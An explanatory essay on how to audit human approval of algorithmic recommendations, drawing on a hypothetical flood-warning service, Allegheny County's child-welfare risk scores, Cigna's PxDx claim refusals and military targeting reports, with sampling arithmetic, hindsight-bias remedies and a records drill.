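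The director had more time than either of them, with 45 minutes left before the last safe moment to start an evacuation, but "low risk" gave the director no reason to use it. That is a good defence for how the director responded to the message. The director also answers for the service, though, and has to explain why the alarm went to an empty desk, why the regional desk could drop a doubt without anyone noticing, and who approved the longer warning delay. If the audit trail has an approval for the new model but none for the filter setting, the missing approval is a finding about management, regardless of what anyone did at 02:14.

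### Reviewing many decisions at once

The reviewer can't tell from one night's file whether leaving the panel unopened was the officer's lapse or the whole shift's normal practice. People reviewing single incidents may tend to conclude that it was a lapse. Just Security notes that critics have often accused states of blaming accidents for harm in war when the cause was arguably systemic. To distinguish a lapse from normal practice, someone has to look at the decisions that nobody complained about.

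Three figures are easy to get from most logs, and each has an innocent and a worrying explanation.

| Measure | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | The advice is good | Staff accept whatever appears | Compare overrides on sound and faulty advice |
| Short time per approval | The cases are simple | Nobody reads them | See which panels staff opened |
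| Many missing reasons | The form is awkward | Staff have no reasons to give | See whether the gaps follow one form, one person or one hour of the night |

The last check, often the quickest, is when the boxes were left blank. If the blanks cluster between 03:00 and 05:00 regardless of who is on duty, the service probably needs another person on that shift more than it needs a memo about record-keeping.

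Workload limits what these figures can mean. An officer who handles 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has at most two minutes for each on average. If breaks, phone calls and handovers take 90 minutes, the average falls to about 98 seconds. A manager can work this out from the rota before anyone has logged an approval. If the procedure needs five minutes per recommendation, the officer can't be following it for every recommendation.

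The officer may have overridden none of the 240 recommendations. Suppose 1% of them are wrong and the officer always notices. The chance that a shift contains no wrong recommendation is 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%, so one shift without an override is only mild grounds for suspicion. Ten such shifts in a row would be very hard to explain by luck.

Reviewers can't read every record, so they need to know how many to sample. If 1% of records are defective, a random sample of *n* records contains no defective ones with probability 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so a reviewer has to sample 299 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one defective record. At ten minutes a record, that takes about 50 hours.

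The sum is correct only if the reviewer recognises every defect in the sampled records. A reviewer who misses one defect in five needs 373 records. The sample also has to come from the whole period. A sample of 299 records from one quiet week may all be sound because no gauge froze that week. Finding 299 clean records would show only that a defect rate of 1% or more is unlikely, so some of the other records could still be defective.

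Complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample, because most people don't complain. ProPublica reported that the US health insurer Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal a certain kind of refusal. At that rate, a reviewer who studied only appeals would miss 95% of those refusals.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

An override rate is much more useful if the reviewer knows which recommendations were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a rare case in which researchers could find this out. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. The tool gives each case a score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records such as past contact with the welfare and justice systems. When the predicted risk that a child will be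 removed from home is high enough, the screen labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

After the tool went live in August 2016, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen incorrect scores. The researchers compared the scores shown to staff with scores recalculated from corrected data, for cases up to the end of 2017. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were wrong by enough to add or remove the "mandatory" label.

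Staff investigated 66% of the cases that carried the label, and 57% of those that carried it only because of the fault. So they departed from the advice more often when it was wrong than they did overall, although each departure needed a supervisor's agreement.

Staff did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others. The social workers' result matters because it doesn't depend on assuming the recalculated score is correct.

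A manager who saw only that staff had rejected a third of "mandatory" investigations might have concluded that they needed discipline. With the recalculated scores, some of those rejections look like good decisions. But staff still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases, and the records can't show whether anybody noticed a wrong score. A worker who heard something alarming on the phone could have made the right decision while barely looking at the score.

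De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some reasons for the result. The workers could still open the original records, which often contained the right information, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers studied real past decisions and couldn't vary these conditions, so they couldn't establish how much each one mattered. New staff who have always had a score on screen might do worse.

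The study was possible only because the county had kept the scores it displayed. The researchers couldn't reproduce the fault, so they couldn't calculate the wrong scores that earlier cases would have received. Apart from the fault, some recalculated inputs differed because the details of a case change. For example, the person identified as the perpetrator on the day of the call may not be the person identified a year later. The flood service would have the same trouble if it kept its forecasts but not the gauge readings as they stood at the time.

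### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a Cigna process called PxDx, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for it. If they don't match, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor for refusal. Internal documents showed that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

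At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. A person reading at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute can read about five words in 1.2 seconds.

The number of refusals is strong evidence even without the timer. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard, and one doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If that doctor worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, they had at most 9.5 seconds per claim on average.

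Cigna disputes the account. It told ProPublica that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. In court papers, it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about the 1.2 seconds and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using the process to decide whether some services were medically necessary.

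Some patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that this wording can't mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

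At that stage of a case, a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so it did not decide whether the 1.2 seconds was accurate. The case is still open. On 30 October 2026 the patients asked to represent a class of 3 million members (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026).

The same order shows how much can depend on a missing document. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter to the patient and that the files of three plaintiffs contained no such letter. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx but offered no evidence of this. The court accepted that Cigna hadn't used PxDx on those three plaintiffs' insurance claims and dismissed their legal claims about its use. A missing letter is good evidence that PxDx wasn't used only if Cigna reliably sends one after every PxDx refusal.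 A field in every insurance claim's record naming the review method would have been better evidence for both sides.

### What timing can and cannot prove

A timer shows the most somebody could have read, provided it covers all the time they spent. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim did not study the patient's history. The time does not show whether the refusal was right under Cigna's policy, and much of the judgement had been made years before, when the list was written. Short times are a problem in this case because the plan promised that a doctor would decide each claim. A service that had openly automated the same step would have to justify the list instead.

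Timers can also miss work. An officer might read a list of 50 forecasts for ten minutes and then approve them all with one click, and a badly designed log would record ten minutes for one forecast and nothing for the other 49. A long time proves even less, because a case can stay open on the screen while the officer does something else. A record of whether anyone opened the gauge readings is usually better evidence than a short or long time.

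Some averages are calculated from totals rather than timed. An opinion article in War on the Rocks divides one day by the 1,000 strikes that the US reportedly made in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which gives about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That would be the time available if one team had made every decision in turn, starting that morning. If 20 teams had worked in parallel, each decision could have taken 29 minutes. Some of the work could also have been finished weeks earlier. The figure is a fair reason to ask for the logs, but reviewers can't use it in place of them.

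Recollections are even weaker evidence of how a decision was made. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target from Lavender, a system that, according to the magazine, marked suspected militants in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed the magazine's account and said that its analysts had to examine targets independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since a rule requiring independent examination doesn't ensure that officers carry one out. Someone else might also have checked each target for longer before the officer saw it. To settle the dispute, an investigator would need records of how long each file was open, what the officer looked at, and how many targets officers rejected.

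Once managers have timing records, they may use them to make people work faster. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, reported that Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on cases. Debby Day, a former medical director there, said that her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy and warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job. She had been finding errors in patients' files. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed tests for epilepsy, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain refusal. On a scorecard, the time she spent on such checks would have looked like slow work. A service that logs approval times for review should therefore keep them out of performance targets, or at least report them next to the number of errors each person caught.

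### Judging the night without knowing about the flood

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was. Everyone who reviews the flood file knows that the district flooded, so a gauge that stopped at 23:50 looks to them like an obvious warning.

The file's organisation makes this worse. Somebody has already removed the irrelevant events, so the reviewer sees a page with only the seven or eight relevant ones. The duty officer saw those events among forecasts for other districts, phone calls and messages that turned out not to matter. The review file should therefore include everything that was on the officer's screens between 02:10 and 02:14, even though most of it does not help explain the flood.

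A service can also have the decision reviewed with the outcome hidden. It can cut the record off at 02:14, remove the date, mix it with records from nights when nothing happened, and ask officers from another region what they would have done. If 16 out of 20 would have accepted the forecast without opening the gauge readings, the duty officer did what most officers would do, and the service should change the screen. If only two would have, the duty officer has more to explain. The test is imperfect because people doing an exercise in the afternoon are more alert than people at work at 02:14, and some may recognise the flood.

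The reviewer needs to know the outcome to find out what caused the flood response to fail. Nobody would have replayed the forecast with a corrected gauge if the district had stayed dry. But the reviewer should disregard the outcome when deciding whether a person acted reasonably. It's sensible to write separate findings on these two questions, and to assign them to different people if possible. The article in War on the Rocks cites the US review of a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the analysts saw and what they assumed. A reviewer can do this only with records made before the outcome was known.

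### Blame that falls on the operator

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how operators of automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

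Detailed records could make this more likely. In the flood file, the duty officer has an entry for accepting the forecast, a written reason, and a list of the panels they opened and didn't open. The commander has one confirmation. Whoever lengthened the warning delay may have no entry. An investigator who follows the evidence will spend most of their time on the officer, because the officer's software logged the most.

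Records can also protect operators, since a copy of the screen can show that a warning never appeared, but only if the organisation kept the copy and gives it to the officer. It is better to hold senior people's decisions to the same standard. The threshold, the filter setting, the number of recommendations per shift and the time allowed for each should all have a named approver, a date and a reason. The review can then start with those entries and examine the officer's decision last.

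Cigna's case suggests that records from higher in an organization can change where people look for the cause of a problem. The scorecards named individual doctors, and on their own they would have pointed to careless doctors. ProPublica also had a 2014 company presentation about adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. In it, Cigna estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals and save about $2.4 million a year, and acknowledged that it would "create a negative customer experience". A former official said that the legal department had approved the idea of the system. This additional evidence shows that the doctors' speed was part of the system's design.

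Even with good records of senior decisions, newspapers and grieving families may still blame the operator, and an organisation that writes its own records can leave out what embarrasses its managers. Sometimes the operator is at fault. An officer who had plenty of time, saw a clear warning and dismissed it shouldn't escape criticism just because a director also made a mistake.

### Does an approval button demonstrate control?

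On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress held a hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, on the human rights implications of military AI. One witness, Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that having an approval button does not demonstrate human control. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the witnesses' broader warning that human approval may not be enough.

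This is right as a claim about evidence, because a log of approvals has the same weakness as the word "accepted" in the flood log. The federal court in the Cigna case took a similar view of a doctor's click, although it was interpreting an insurance plan, not the law of war.

A button on the screen is not evidence that the staff using it lack control. In Allegheny County, the screen labeled cases "mandatory" and staff needed permission to disagree, yet they disagreed in a third of cases, and more often when the label was wrong.

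A pattern of people deciding differently when the advice is bad would demonstrate control. Unlike the county, an armed force can't easily recalculate the right answer afterwards, but it can plant errors in an exercise. Suppose that commanders review 100 sound recommendations and 100 with a planted fault, such as an out-of-date picture. If they reject 5 of the sound ones and 60 of the faulty ones, their approval is a real check, though it still lets 40 errors through. If they reject 5 of each, their approval is not a check, because they are no more likely to reject a faulty recommendation than a sound one.

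The exercise should use the real time limits, because a commander who catches 60 faults with ten minutes for each might catch only 10 with one minute each. Even a good result shows only how commanders perform in general. To review a particular strike, such as the one on the Minab school, an inquiry would still need to establish what the commander saw, how long they had, what they could have done instead, and why they agreed.

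### A drill before the incident

An organisation can test whether its records are good enough for a review before anything goes badly wrong. It can give an outsider the records of one old decision and time how long they take to review it.

1. Pick a decision at random from at least six months ago. Staff shouldn't choose it, because they will choose one with a tidy file, and nobody should know the choice in advance.
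2. Give the records to somebody from outside the team, such as an officer from a neighbouring fire service. The outsider may ask where things are kept but may not ask what happened.
3. Have the outsider reconstruct the decision: which inputs and version produced the advice, what each person saw, what they did and why, and who had approved the settings. The outsider should also replay the forecast once as it was and once with a changed input.
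4. Time each answer separately, and write down every question that the records can't answer.
5. Only then interview the people involved. Anything important that they add is another gap, and anything they contradict needs a closer look.

For the flood service, the results might look like this.

| Question | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which model version gave the forecast? | 4 minutes | Found |
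| When did each gauge reading last change? | 50 minutes | Found, by reading through the raw values |
| What was on the officer's screen? | 10 minutes | Numbers saved, but no copy of the screen |
| Why did the commander agree? | 35 minutes | No reason recorded |
| Who approved the gauge warning delay? | 3 hours | The supplier found an email |
| What would a higher river level have given? | 1 day | The old model wouldn't start |

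Delays in finding records matter as well as gaps in them. An investigator can wait 50 minutes to learn when a gauge last changed, but a director deciding whether to reverse an order can't, so the service should calculate that time automatically and display it. The supplier was able to find the email about the warning delay this time, but it might not be able to after the employee who sent it has left.

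Each gap needs a deadline and a named person to fix it. The service should then repeat the drill with a different decision, because by then someone will have tidied the first file.
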